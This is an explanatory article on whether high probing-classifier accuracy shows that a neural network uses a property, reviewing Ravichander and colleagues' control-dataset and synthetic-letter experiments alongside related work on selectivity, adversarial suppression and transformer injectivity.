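# "Probing the Probing Paradigm": Does High Probe Accuracy Show That a Model Uses a Property?

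## What a probe measures and what was being inferred from it

Probing is used to find out what information a neural network holds about its input. A researcher takes the numbers that the network computes for, say, a sentence, and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentence from them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) asked whether a probe's success shows that the network relies on the property to do its own task. It concluded that it does not, because probes recovered the property about as well from networks trained on data in which it could not help as from ordinary networks. The paper went online in May 2020 and was published in April 2021 at EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

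### Sentences as vectors

A *representation* is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes for an input. In this paper, the part of each network called the *sentence encoder* computes one vector per sentence. It starts from *word embeddings*, one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Researchers can set these to random values and let the training task adjust them, or start with *pretrained* embeddings, which a method such as GloVe or fastText has derived from a large body of text. The simplest encoder averages the embeddings of a sentence's words. This discards word order, as Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the words one at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. A BiLSTM does this in both directions.

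The encoders' task is *natural language inference* (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. The premise "The nurse locked the cabinet before she left" entails "Somebody locked the cabinet" and contradicts "Nobody touched the cabinet". It is neutral toward "The cabinet held morphine" because it leaves open what was inside. The network encodes the two sentences separately, and a final classifier chooses among the three labels from the two vectors. Ravichander and colleagues use the MultiNLI dataset, which has 392,702 labelled pairs for training.

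### Probing for tense

"Probing the Probing Paradigm" illustrates the method with an experiment by Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. They first trained encoders on natural language inference (NLI). (Ravichander and colleagues describe the training data as MultiNLI, but it also included an older dataset, SNLI, for about a million pairs in all.) They then froze the encoders' weights and used the encoders to turn new sentences from a corpus of books into vectors. An automatic parser labelled each sentence as past or present according to the verb of its main clause. They trained a second classifier, the *probe*, on 100,000 of these vectors with their tense labels, and tested it on 10,000 others.

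Half the sentences were in each tense, so guessing would score 50%. On the three NLI-trained encoders the probe scored between 79.7% and 86.7%.

The encoders' result is less impressive when compared with the baseline, a plain average of pretrained fastText embeddings with no encoder, which scored 89.1%. Conneau and colleagues' explanation is that embeddings carry the tense of individual verbs, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence. So a high probe score does not by itself show that NLI training contributed to the tense information. The tense task and nine others became part of SentEval, a public toolkit for evaluating sentence vectors, from which Ravichander and colleagues took their probing tasks.

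*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), who also co-wrote "Probing the Probing Paradigm", uses the following notation. The model f maps an input x to a prediction of y. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of z, the property of interest. In the tense experiment, y is the NLI label and z is the tense. The model is trained on a dataset that pairs x with y, and the probe on one that pairs x with z. The labels y shape the weights of f, but training and scoring g involve neither those labels nor the layers of f above layer l.

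### Decodable, useful, used

Three different things might be true of tense. Tense is *decodable* if a probe predicts it from the representation better than chance, and the experiment above establishes that much. It is *useful for the task* if knowing it helps to predict the correct answers in a given dataset. Anyone could check this from the dataset alone, for instance by counting whether MultiNLI pairs whose verbs differ in tense are neutral more often than other pairs. Tense is *used by the model* if its encoding in the representation affects the outputs, so that altering the encoding would change some of the network's answers.

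A network may not use a property that is useful for a task, because another cue is enough. It may also keep using a property that helped in training when it is tested on data where that property no longer helps. The paper questions the inference that a network uses a property because a probe can decode it, which Belinkov thinks was "largely taken for granted" in early work.

Conneau and colleagues write that if the probe succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information", which is a careful claim about decodability only. But they object to ordinary benchmarks because these make it "difficult to pinpoint the information a model is relying upon", which is a concern about use. Probing was thus presented as a way to learn what information a model uses, but its results did not quite show that.

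Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks to compute nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)) and tested which procedure the networks followed. One possible procedure updates a running total at every number, while another computes each bracket separately and stores the subtotals until they are needed. The two procedures predict different sequences of intermediate values, so they trained linear probes to recover each sequence from the hidden states. For expressions with nine numbers, the recovered values correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket procedure. They wrote that high accuracy "indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network".

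Hupkes and colleagues assume that if a network computes some information, or merely keeps track of it, one should be able to extract it. This premise is reasonable, but it only lets one infer from failed extraction that the information is absent, not from successful extraction that the network computes it, let alone uses it. Adi and colleagues make roughly the first inference when they say that a property no classifier can recover is not encoded, or not in a useful way. The conclusion of Hupkes and colleagues probably has more support than their premise gives it, because they tested a rival hypothesis that did clearly worse and because the running total ends at the number the network has to output. Neither reason applies to a probe for tense in an NLI model.

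Ravichander and colleagues name three more studies as examples of using probes to pinpoint what models rely on, and these fit the description unevenly:

- Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction*, fit it exactly. They probed models that label the relation between two entities in a sentence, and said that probing makes it easier to "pinpoint the information a model is relying on".
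- Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, treated a probe's accuracy at, for example, classifying questions as "a proxy for learning this skill". That is a claim about what a chatbot has learned, and it stops somewhat short of a claim about what it uses when it replies.
- Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, took a successful probe as evidence that a language model was "computing or keeping track of" whether a subject was singular or plural. They also altered the hidden states and looked at what happened to the model's predictions, so their case does not rest on probing alone.

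### The case for the inference

There is a respectable argument for inferring use from probe accuracy. Alt and colleagues put it most directly when they say that the representations they probe "also directly inform the relation prediction". In models of this kind, the final classifier has access to the sentence only through the sentence vector, and training has adjusted the vector to suit that classifier. If a simple probe can find tense in the vector, the final classifier presumably can too. Hupkes and colleagues make the argument more precise for linear probes. Where the hidden layer feeds straight into the output layer, a linear probe has much the same kind of access to it as the output layer has. They warn that a more complex probe could pick up "features that are not actually used by the network".

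The argument shows that the information is available. Concluding that the model uses it requires the further assumption that training removes whatever the final classifier does not need. Ordinary training has no step that does this, because the loss function penalises wrong labels but not surplus information.

A vector can also encode information for reasons unrelated to any task. Adi and colleagues found that a classifier could sort sentences into eight length bands from their averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against about 20% for always choosing the most common band. Nobody had designed the averages to record length, but word vectors are roughly centred on zero, so averaging more of them tends to produce a shorter vector. The vector's length therefore carries information about the number of words in the sentence.

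Alt and colleagues' own results fit poorly with the inference. In some runs they replaced each entity mention with a tag for its type and grammatical role. For a convolutional network, this raised the relation extraction score (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 55.9 to 59.5, but a probe's accuracy at recovering the type of one of the two entities fell from 85.8% to 60.9%. Replacing the mentions also changed the input, so this is not a clean test of whether the network uses entity type. Still, if the probe's accuracy measured how much entity type contributes to the task, we would expect the two numbers to move together.

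### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

Researchers already had a different worry, that a high probe score might reflect the probe more than the representation. A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough capacity and labelled examples it can learn that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. The representation then only has to identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word form and gave that same tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. This is a *control task*. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can do well only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They then defined

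selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried it on the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model whose hidden states researchers used as word representations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
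| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large MLP learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that probes on that layer rely on it.

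*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues, in effect, against an assumption behind the selectivity measure, that a representation cannot help with random labels. Its method, which reads out a property by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By the selectivity measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

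Even so, the check is still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the remedy for doubts about a probe's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes on two current language models, using control labels that depend on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning instead of on a word.

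The tense probe has a more direct safeguard against memorisation. Conneau and colleagues built the data so that no main-verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences. A probe that had only memorised "walked" as past tense would therefore score no better on the test. Ravichander and colleagues kept this design, so they can rule out memorised verbs as the explanation of their own results.

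Even if the memorisation problem were solved completely, so that a probe recovered tense every time and did no better than chance on random labels, this would not show that the model uses tense. Suppose a toy network's representation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for past and −1 for present, and the second is a score that bears on the network's task. If the output layer gives the first coordinate a weight of zero, a linear probe recovers tense perfectly, yet flipping that coordinate never changes an output. If that weight is made large and nothing else is changed, the outputs depend on tense, but the representation is the same, so every probe has the same accuracy and selectivity as before.

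No measurement of f_l(x) and z alone can distinguish these two networks, because they differ only in the layers above. To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change something and observe the effect. Some later experiments alter the representation itself. Ravichander and colleagues instead changed the training data so that learning the property could not help the model do its task.

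## Language-inference datasets in which the probed property never varies

Ravichander and colleagues made tense useless by training networks only on past-tense sentences. If every premise and hypothesis has the same tense, tense cannot help a network choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. Ravichander and colleagues call such training data a *control dataset*. In Belinkov's notation, the property z takes a single value throughout the data, so knowing z cannot improve a guess at the label y, either alone or combined with other information.

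### How they cut the datasets from MultiNLI

"Probing the Probing Paradigm" finds past-tense pairs by running a parser over MultiNLI and keeping only pairs in which both main verbs are tagged as past tense. For example, "The committee rejected the plan" would be kept if it were paired with "The committee met", but not if it were paired with "The plan is popular". The paper builds two more datasets in the same way, one in which the main clause always has a singular subject and one in which it always has a singular direct object. In each case, it fixes the value that leaves more pairs.

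| Property held constant | Value | Training pairs | Share of MultiNLI's 392,702 | Evaluation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Past | 69,652 | 18% | 1,678 |
| Subject number | Singular | 102,452 | 26% | 2,584 |
| Object number | Singular | 43,178 | 11% | 1,060 |

The networks trained on these datasets are the *controlled models*. The full MultiNLI dataset is four to nine times as large, so the researchers also trained *comparison models* on ordinary MultiNLI samples of the same three sizes.

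"Probing the Probing Paradigm" uses four encoders. CBOW ("continuous bag of words") adds up the embeddings of a sentence's words. The other three are BiLSTMs, which differ in how they turn their hidden states into one vector. BiLSTM-Last takes the last state, BiLSTM-Avg takes the average, and BiLSTM-Max takes the largest value in each dimension. All four start from pretrained 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings and adjust them during training. The final classifier receives the premise vector, the hypothesis vector, their difference and their element-by-element product.

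The probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. It learns from sentences with both values of the property, even when the encoder was trained on only one value. As in the original tense task, no word that decides a label (here the main verb, the subject or the object) occurs in both the probe's training and test sentences.

### The probe scores barely change

The table gives probe accuracy for two of the four encoders. Chance is 50%.

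| Property | Encoder | Comparison model | Controlled model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | BiLSTM-Max | 81.14 | 81.04 | 0.10 |
| Tense | BiLSTM-Last | 80.43 | 78.44 | 1.99 |
| Subject number | BiLSTM-Max | 78.56 | 79.51 | −0.95 |
| Subject number | BiLSTM-Last | 81.52 | 78.90 | 2.62 |
| Object number | BiLSTM-Max | 74.79 | 72.44 | 2.35 |
| Object number | BiLSTM-Last | 72.65 | 72.82 | −0.17 |

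Four encoders and three properties give 12 pairs of models. The comparison model scores higher in 10 of them, by at most 2.6 points. Across all 12 pairs, the comparison models average 78.5%, which is 28.5 points above chance, and the controlled models average 0.8 points less than that.

It is hard to tell whether even that small gap is real. Ten out of twelve is a fairly consistent lead, but the paper reports only one score per model and doesn't show how much that score would vary if the training were repeated. Elsewhere in the paper, what look like three training runs of the same encoder on the same data differ by up to 0.85 points in NLI accuracy.

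The controlled models learned to do NLI. On evaluation pairs filtered like their training data, they scored between 58% and 67%, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 37% to 40%. They beat the comparison models on these pairs in 11 cases out of 12, probably because they had trained on the same kind of pairs. Ravichander and colleagues take the higher scores as confirmation that the property is not useful on these pairs, but a property that never varies cannot be useful, whatever the scores are.

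### What the word embeddings contribute

NLI training did not reward the controlled models for learning tense, but the models started with pretrained GloVe vectors. GloVe derives a word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large corpus, so "walked" and "walks" have different vectors before NLI training. The difference may also be similar enough across verbs for a probe to detect tense in verbs it was not trained on. In *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019) used two similar kinds of embeddings, word2vec and fastText, and averaged the difference between the base form and an inflected form over ten verbs. Adding this average to the base form of another verb often gave a vector close to the right inflected form.

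Training on past-tense pairs is unlikely to erase such differences, because it adjusts only the embeddings of words that occur in the training data. A present-tense verb that never occurs there keeps its GloVe vector. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probing a model that uses pretrained embeddings measures the combined results of NLI and whatever task produced the embeddings.

To measure the effect of pretrained word embeddings, "Probing the Probing Paradigm" trained the encoders with GloVe embeddings and again with random ones. This experiment apparently used all of MultiNLI. With random embeddings, CBOW's tense score fell from 83.74% to 60.14%, and BiLSTM-Max's from 78.34% to 62.89%. The scores for subject number fell less, by 4 to 10 points. The models with random embeddings were also 5 to 7 points worse at NLI, so they are weaker overall, but that drop is much smaller than the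 24 points CBOW lost on tense. Most of the tense information the probe decoded therefore came from the pretrained embeddings.

This still leaves 10 to 20 points above chance that pretraining cannot explain. The researchers then repeated the first experiment with random embeddings, so that NLI was the only task any of the networks had been trained on. Controlled and comparison models both scored between 61% and 71%. The comparison models were ahead in only 7 of the 12 pairs, by 0.3 points on average. So a probe can decode a property even when the model has had no pretraining and the property is not useful in the training data.

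These scores are low, however, and they may not reflect anything that the networks learned. On the same probing tasks, Conneau and colleagues tried a Naive Bayes classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains, weighted by their frequency. It scored 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number. The networks with random embeddings scored 61–64%, 67–71% and 62–65%. They are thus about as informative as a list of words for number, and a good deal less informative for tense. (A classifier that knows nothing but the sentence's length already gets 56.5% on tense.)

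A sum of random word vectors still contains some information about which words were summed, including other verbs that help predict the main verb's tense. A probe could use this information to reach 61% even if NLI training had contributed nothing.

### Encoders that nobody trained

Probing an untrained encoder with random embeddings would show how much NLI training contributes, but Ravichander and colleagues report no such score. The closest result is from Conneau and colleagues, who probed encoders with random weights but pretrained fastText embeddings.

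| Encoder | Training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-Max | None | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM-Max | NLI | 86.7 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| BiLSTM-Last | None | 84.9 | 84.7 | 74.7 |
| BiLSTM-Last | NLI | 79.7 | 79.3 | 71.3 |
| Gated ConvNet | None | 78.2 | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Gated ConvNet | NLI | 81.3 | 77.5 | 74.4 |

NLI training made all three properties harder to decode from both BiLSTMs. It improved decoding only for the gated ConvNet, a convolutional network, by 3 to 5 points.

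A similar pattern appears in Ravichander and colleagues' own numbers, though they do not comment on it. With GloVe embeddings, every BiLSTM has a lower probe score after training on all of MultiNLI than after training on one of the smaller ordinary samples. The largest drop is for BiLSTM-Last on subject number, from 81.52% to 71.82%. CBOW's scores hardly change. If these models differ only in the amount of training data, as they seem to, then more NLI training removed information about tense and number.

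According to the paper's abstract, "models can learn to encode linguistic properties even if they are not needed". "Retain" would have been safer than "learn", because pretrained embeddings probably contained the information from the start, and nobody has shown that training added it to the models with random embeddings.

Even so, we can't infer that a model uses a property from the fact that a probe can decode it. Untrained encoders are, if anything, a more extreme counterexample, because they have no task for which tense could be useful, yet a probe for tense scores 89.2% on one of them. Conneau and colleagues had published this result two years earlier, but they read it as evidence that the BiLSTM architecture is well suited to representing sentences.

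A defender of the inference from probe accuracy to use could object that an untrained encoder isn't a fair test, because only training makes a vector suit the classifier above it. The control datasets avoid this objection. The models trained on them could do their task, and the property was still decodable even though it was useless for that task.

### Whether ordinary MultiNLI needs tense

Comparing the two kinds of model makes most sense if tense is useless to one and useful to the other. Nobody has shown that tense is useful in ordinary MultiNLI, and the existing evidence suggests that it helps very little.

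Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* and sorted its development pairs by grammatical features. The tenses matched in 69% of pairs. The most common label among these was entailment, at 37%, compared with about 35% in the whole set. Of the pairs with a negation, 48% were contradictions. So a model could improve its label predictions by detecting negation, but hardly at all by detecting matching tenses alone.

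Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, tagged a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs from the development set, mostly by hand. The two sentences differed in tense in 10% of pairs from the genres used in training and in 4% of pairs from other genres. A BiLSTM got 64% and 71% of the pairs that differed in tense right, close to its overall accuracy of about 67%.

These are coarse measures, and tense could still matter in combination with the rest of a sentence. "Jane has arrived in London" entails that she is there now, while "Jane will arrive in London" does not. Kober and colleagues built a dataset of 11,138 pairs in which entailment depends on tense and aspect, and they write that MultiNLI and similar datasets contain no substantial proportion of such pairs. Two BiLSTMs they trained on other NLI datasets scored 51% and 58% on the new pairs, below the 78% that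 always answering "no entailment" would have scored.

If tense is nearly useless in both kinds of training data, it is not surprising that models trained on them get similar probe scores. Someone who believed that probe accuracy tracks usefulness would also predict similar scores, but near 50% rather than near 80%. A better comparison would have included a third group of models, trained on data like Kober and colleagues', in which the answer depends on tense. Without that group, we do not know how much a probe's accuracy would rise if a network had to learn tense for its task. The counterexample does not need the comparison models, since it consists only of the controlled models' scores.

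### How constant the property really was

The quality of the control datasets depends on the accuracy of the rules that selected them. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their rules to the sentences of the original probing tasks, the results matched the existing labels for 89.4% of sentences on tense, 87.8% on subject number and 88.2% on object number. If the rules were equally unreliable on MultiNLI and made their errors independently, about a fifth of the "past-tense" pairs would contain at least one sentence with the wrong tense.

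The true figure could be lower, because the existing labels also came from a parser. A member of Conneau's team checked 200 test sentences per task by hand and found only 85% of the tense labels correct. Either way, the filter must have removed most of the variation in tense. If probe accuracy depended strongly on a property's usefulness, we would expect a clearer fall than "Probing the Probing Paradigm" reports.

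A more serious problem is that the filter checks only one word per sentence. "She said that he lives in Leeds" counts as past because of "said", although "lives" is present. A sentence with a singular subject can contain any number of plural nouns. Whether those nouns are singular or plural may well help with NLI, and the probe can exploit them because the subject's number is also the most common number in the sentence in 75.9% of the test sentences for subject number. The corresponding figure for object number is 78.7%. Controlled models might therefore encode number partly because it was still useful elsewhere in the sentence. This problem affects tense less, since the verbs in a sentence nearly always agree in tense, so tense is the cleanest of the three cases.

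### Refuting an entailment and refuting a correlation

The paper's subtitle asks whether probing accuracy *entails* task relevance. One good counterexample is enough to refute an entailment, and a controlled model with a tense score of 81% is one. But the paper goes further in a footnote and calls the study evidence that "probing performance does not correlate to task importance". This does not follow, because probing performance can be high in some cases where the property is irrelevant to the task and still correlate with task importance overall.

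A test for a correlation would have to measure both probe accuracy and importance in many cases. Ravichander and colleagues compared at most two levels of usefulness, and did not measure the higher one. The comparison models did have slightly higher probe accuracy, as a positive correlation would predict.

Later evidence on the correlation is mixed. Belinkov cites 2021 work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) adds that Lovering and colleagues' prediction also took account of the evidence available during fine-tuning.

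By contrast, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 32 transformers, the accuracy of probes for sentence structure did not significantly predict how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The two studies measure different things, and neither settles whether probe accuracy is a useful rough guide to what a model uses.

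### Useless in training, but perhaps still used

There is also a gap between showing that tense was useless to the controlled models and showing that they did not use it. Suppose a network computes its score for "entailment" as

s = w·u + v·t + b,

where t is +1 for past and −1 for present, u is everything else in the representation, and w, v and b are learned weights. In the past-tense dataset t is always +1, so the score is w·u + (v + b). The training data can determine only the sum v + b. A network with v = 0 and b = 1 gives exactly the same answers on this data as one with v = 2 and b = −1.

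On a present-tense sentence, the first network's score stays the same, while the second's drops by 4, which may well change its answer. So the second network uses tense, although tense was useless throughout its training.

Ravichander and colleagues did not alter the representations of their NLI models, and they report the controlled models' NLI accuracy only on pairs where the property has the same value as in training. We therefore cannot tell which of the two networks the controlled models resemble. Data in which the property varies at random, independently of the labels, would be a stricter control. A nonzero v would then add noise to the scores, so training would tend to shrink v.

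## A synthetic task with an irrelevant letter

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a made-up task. In this task, the useless property varies at random during training, unlike tense in the control datasets.

The premise and the hypothesis are strings of a's and b's, up to 30 letters long. The premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, so "abba" entails "aab" but not "bab". The researchers inserted a c into some of the strings, at a random position after the first letter. The probed property is whether a string contains a c.

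### Four ways to place the letter

There are four datasets, each with 20,000 training pairs, and they differ in which strings get a c. The table shows how the same three pairs could look in each dataset.

| Condition | Strings that get a c | abba, aab (entailed) | abba, bab (not entailed) | baab, bba (entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | abcba, aab | abba, bacb | bacab, bbca |
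| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | abcba, aab | abcba, bab | baab, bba |
| Partial | All strings that begin with a | abcba, aacb | abcba, bab | baab, bba |
| Full | Both strings of every entailed pair | abcba, aacb | abba, bab | baacb, bcba |

In Noise, c is useless. In Uncorrelated, a c in the premise does not predict the answer by itself, because the hypothesis may begin with either letter. But it indicates the premise's first letter, so a network could combine it with the first letter of the hypothesis.

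"Partial" is a misleading name, because a network could solve the whole task by checking whether each string has a c and comparing the results. If every string that begins with a has a c and no other string does, then a string without a c must begin with b. The premise therefore entails the hypothesis exactly when both strings have a c or neither does. The paper's footnote is mistaken that c can stand in for an initial a but a network still has to check for an initial b.

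Full requires no comparison, because a c in either string means the pair is entailed. Noise is therefore the only condition in which c cannot help.

### The probe finds the letter in all four

Ravichander and colleagues trained a BiLSTM-Last encoder with 200 hidden units on each dataset. They trained the probe, which had one hidden layer of 200 units, on separate strings in which c occurred at random, so it could not detect c indirectly by recognising an initial a. Always guessing the more common answer would have given 50.2% accuracy.

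| Condition | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy for c |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | 100% | 93.6% |
| Partial | 100% | 91.1% |
| Full | 100% | 100% |

In the tense experiment, a network might have used tense even though tense was useless in training. The Noise result fills this gap, because the network made no errors on 5,000 new pairs in which c occurred at random. If adding or removing a c had changed its answer on 2% of pairs, one of the two answers would have been wrong each time, and we would expect about 50 errors. The letter therefore had practically no effect on the network's answers, though it may still have affected the network's confidence in them. Yet the probe detected whether c was present with 90% accuracy.

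In Full, the probed property reveals the answer, which provides a comparison that the MultiNLI experiments lacked. The probe was 100% accurate in Full and about 90% accurate in Noise, so its accuracy was higher when the property was useful. But most researchers would consider 90% a strong result, and they could not tell from that number alone that the letter was useless in Noise.

We also don't know whether the network trained on Full used c, since the first letters lead to the same answers. Testing it on pairs for which the two cues give different answers, such as "acb" with "bca", would have settled this, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't report a probe score for an untrained encoder, so we can't say whether training made c easier or harder to detect.

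The researchers also varied the size of the encoder from 10 to 600 hidden units. Task accuracy stayed about the same, but the probe detected c less accurately in the smaller vectors. They had expected a small network to favour information that the task requires. However, probe accuracy also fell in Full, where c is useful, so it isn't clear that the smaller networks favoured relevant information. Larger probes, with up to two layers of 1,000 units, did not reliably detect c better than smaller ones.

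### Training an encoder to hide the letter

If a network can do its task without c, perhaps training can make it discard c. In an appendix, Ravichander and colleagues tried this with *adversarial training*, following a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg.

The method adds a second classifier, the *adversary*, which learns to predict c from each string's vector while the encoder is training. The adversary's weights change to reduce its errors. The method multiplies the adversary's error signal by −λ before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder's weights change to increase those errors. The encoder also learns the main task as usual. A larger λ puts more weight on making c hard to predict.

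The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe on its vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| λ | Adversary, Noise | Fresh probe, Noise | Fresh probe, Uncorrelated | Fresh probe, Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | – | 90.3 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 47.8 | 95.3 | 62.3 | 93.4 |
| 1 | 49.4 | 94.5 | 74.1 | 92.6 |
| 1.5 | 42.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 94.6 |
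| 3 | 47.0 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 |

(The table omits Partial. By the paper's own count, always guessing the more common answer would be right for 99.8% of those strings, although about half of them should contain a c. The dataset may not match its description.)

In Noise with λ = 1, the adversary does no better than guessing, but a fresh probe still detects c with 94.5% accuracy. This is higher than the 90.3% without an adversary, as is the fresh probe's accuracy at every other value of λ. A likely explanation is that whenever the adversary learns a pattern that reveals c, the encoder's next updates can change that pattern, whereas the fresh probe learns from vectors that no longer change.

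The adversary's scores also show that the vector still contained information about c. With λ = 5, the adversary was right only 38.9% of the time, so reversing its answers would make them right 61.1% of the time. It could not be wrong this consistently if the vector had no information about c.

Ravichander and colleagues propose that if a network keeps its task accuracy while a property is successfully suppressed, it did not need the property. They draw no conclusion about the property's importance if suppression fails. The Noise condition shows why, since c resisted suppression at every λ although it was useless by construction. A fall in task accuracy would not show that the property was important either, because the task may be hard to learn under the extra constraint.

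No run in the appendix really tests the first half of the rule. The closest is the Uncorrelated run with λ = 0.5, where task accuracy stayed at 100% while the fresh probe's accuracy fell to 62.3%, still 12 points above the baseline.

Even when suppression works, it shows only that *some* network can do the task without the property. An ordinary network trained on the same data might still use it. For example, an encoder trained to hide c could solve Full from the first letters even if an ordinary encoder relies on c. Later experiments avoid this problem by projecting properties out of the representations of already trained networks.

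### Encoders that lose nothing

Information about an input is hard to destroy completely, because that requires different inputs to end up with the same vector. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this precise. They measure how much a representation f(x) reveals about a property z by the *mutual information*

I(z; f(x)) = H(z) − H(z | f(x)).

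Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z before we know f(x), and H(z | f(x)) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Processing cannot add information, so f(x) contains at most as much information about z as the sentence x does. If f is *one-to-one*, meaning that no two sentences get the same representation, then some function turns f(x) back into x. That function cannot add information either, so x contains at most as much information about z as f(x) does. The two amounts are therefore equal.

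Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a pretrained transformer that computes a vector for each word in its context. They assumed that BERT is one-to-one, reasoning that two of its vectors were extremely unlikely to be identical.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the corresponding claim for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. For any two prompts, the distance between their last-token vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector, and they show that this remains true after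 any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs for each model and layer, and found no two that were identical.

The proof does not cover BERT or the BiLSTMs in the letter task, and some encoders are not one-to-one. CBOW gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. The proof also treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025) tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits.

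If the theorem covers a model, the model's last vector contains information about the tense of the prompt and everything else in it, including whatever the model ignores. The presence of information in that vector therefore can't be evidence that the model uses it.

The theorem also weakens the opposite inference, from a failed probe to missing information, which seemed the safer of the two in early probing work. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail on these models, "it is not because the information is missing". Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. That may be true, but a negative result shows only that a particular kind of probe could not extract the property.

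### What a small probe can extract

Information can be present in a vector and still be out of reach for a given reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages reveal the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. For a reader who can't break it, they are nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

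I_V(f(x) → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | f(x)).

H_V(z | f(x)) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can achieve with access to f(x), and H_V(z) is the lowest loss without it. The difference, H_V(z) − H_V(z | f(x)), is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller V, processing the input can add usable information, as deciphering a message does.

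Probing measures something close to this, where V is the set of classifiers that the probe's architecture allows. The distinction also matters for whether the model uses a property, because the layers above a representation, like the probe, are limited in what they can extract from it.

Recovering a prompt from a transformer's hidden states shows how large the difference can be. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 97.5% with a wider search, at 15 to 28 seconds per token. Their method needs the model's weights and runs the model repeatedly to test guesses. A faster algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, but it also has to run the model. A probe with 200 hidden units makes a single pass over one vector, without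 running the model to test guesses.

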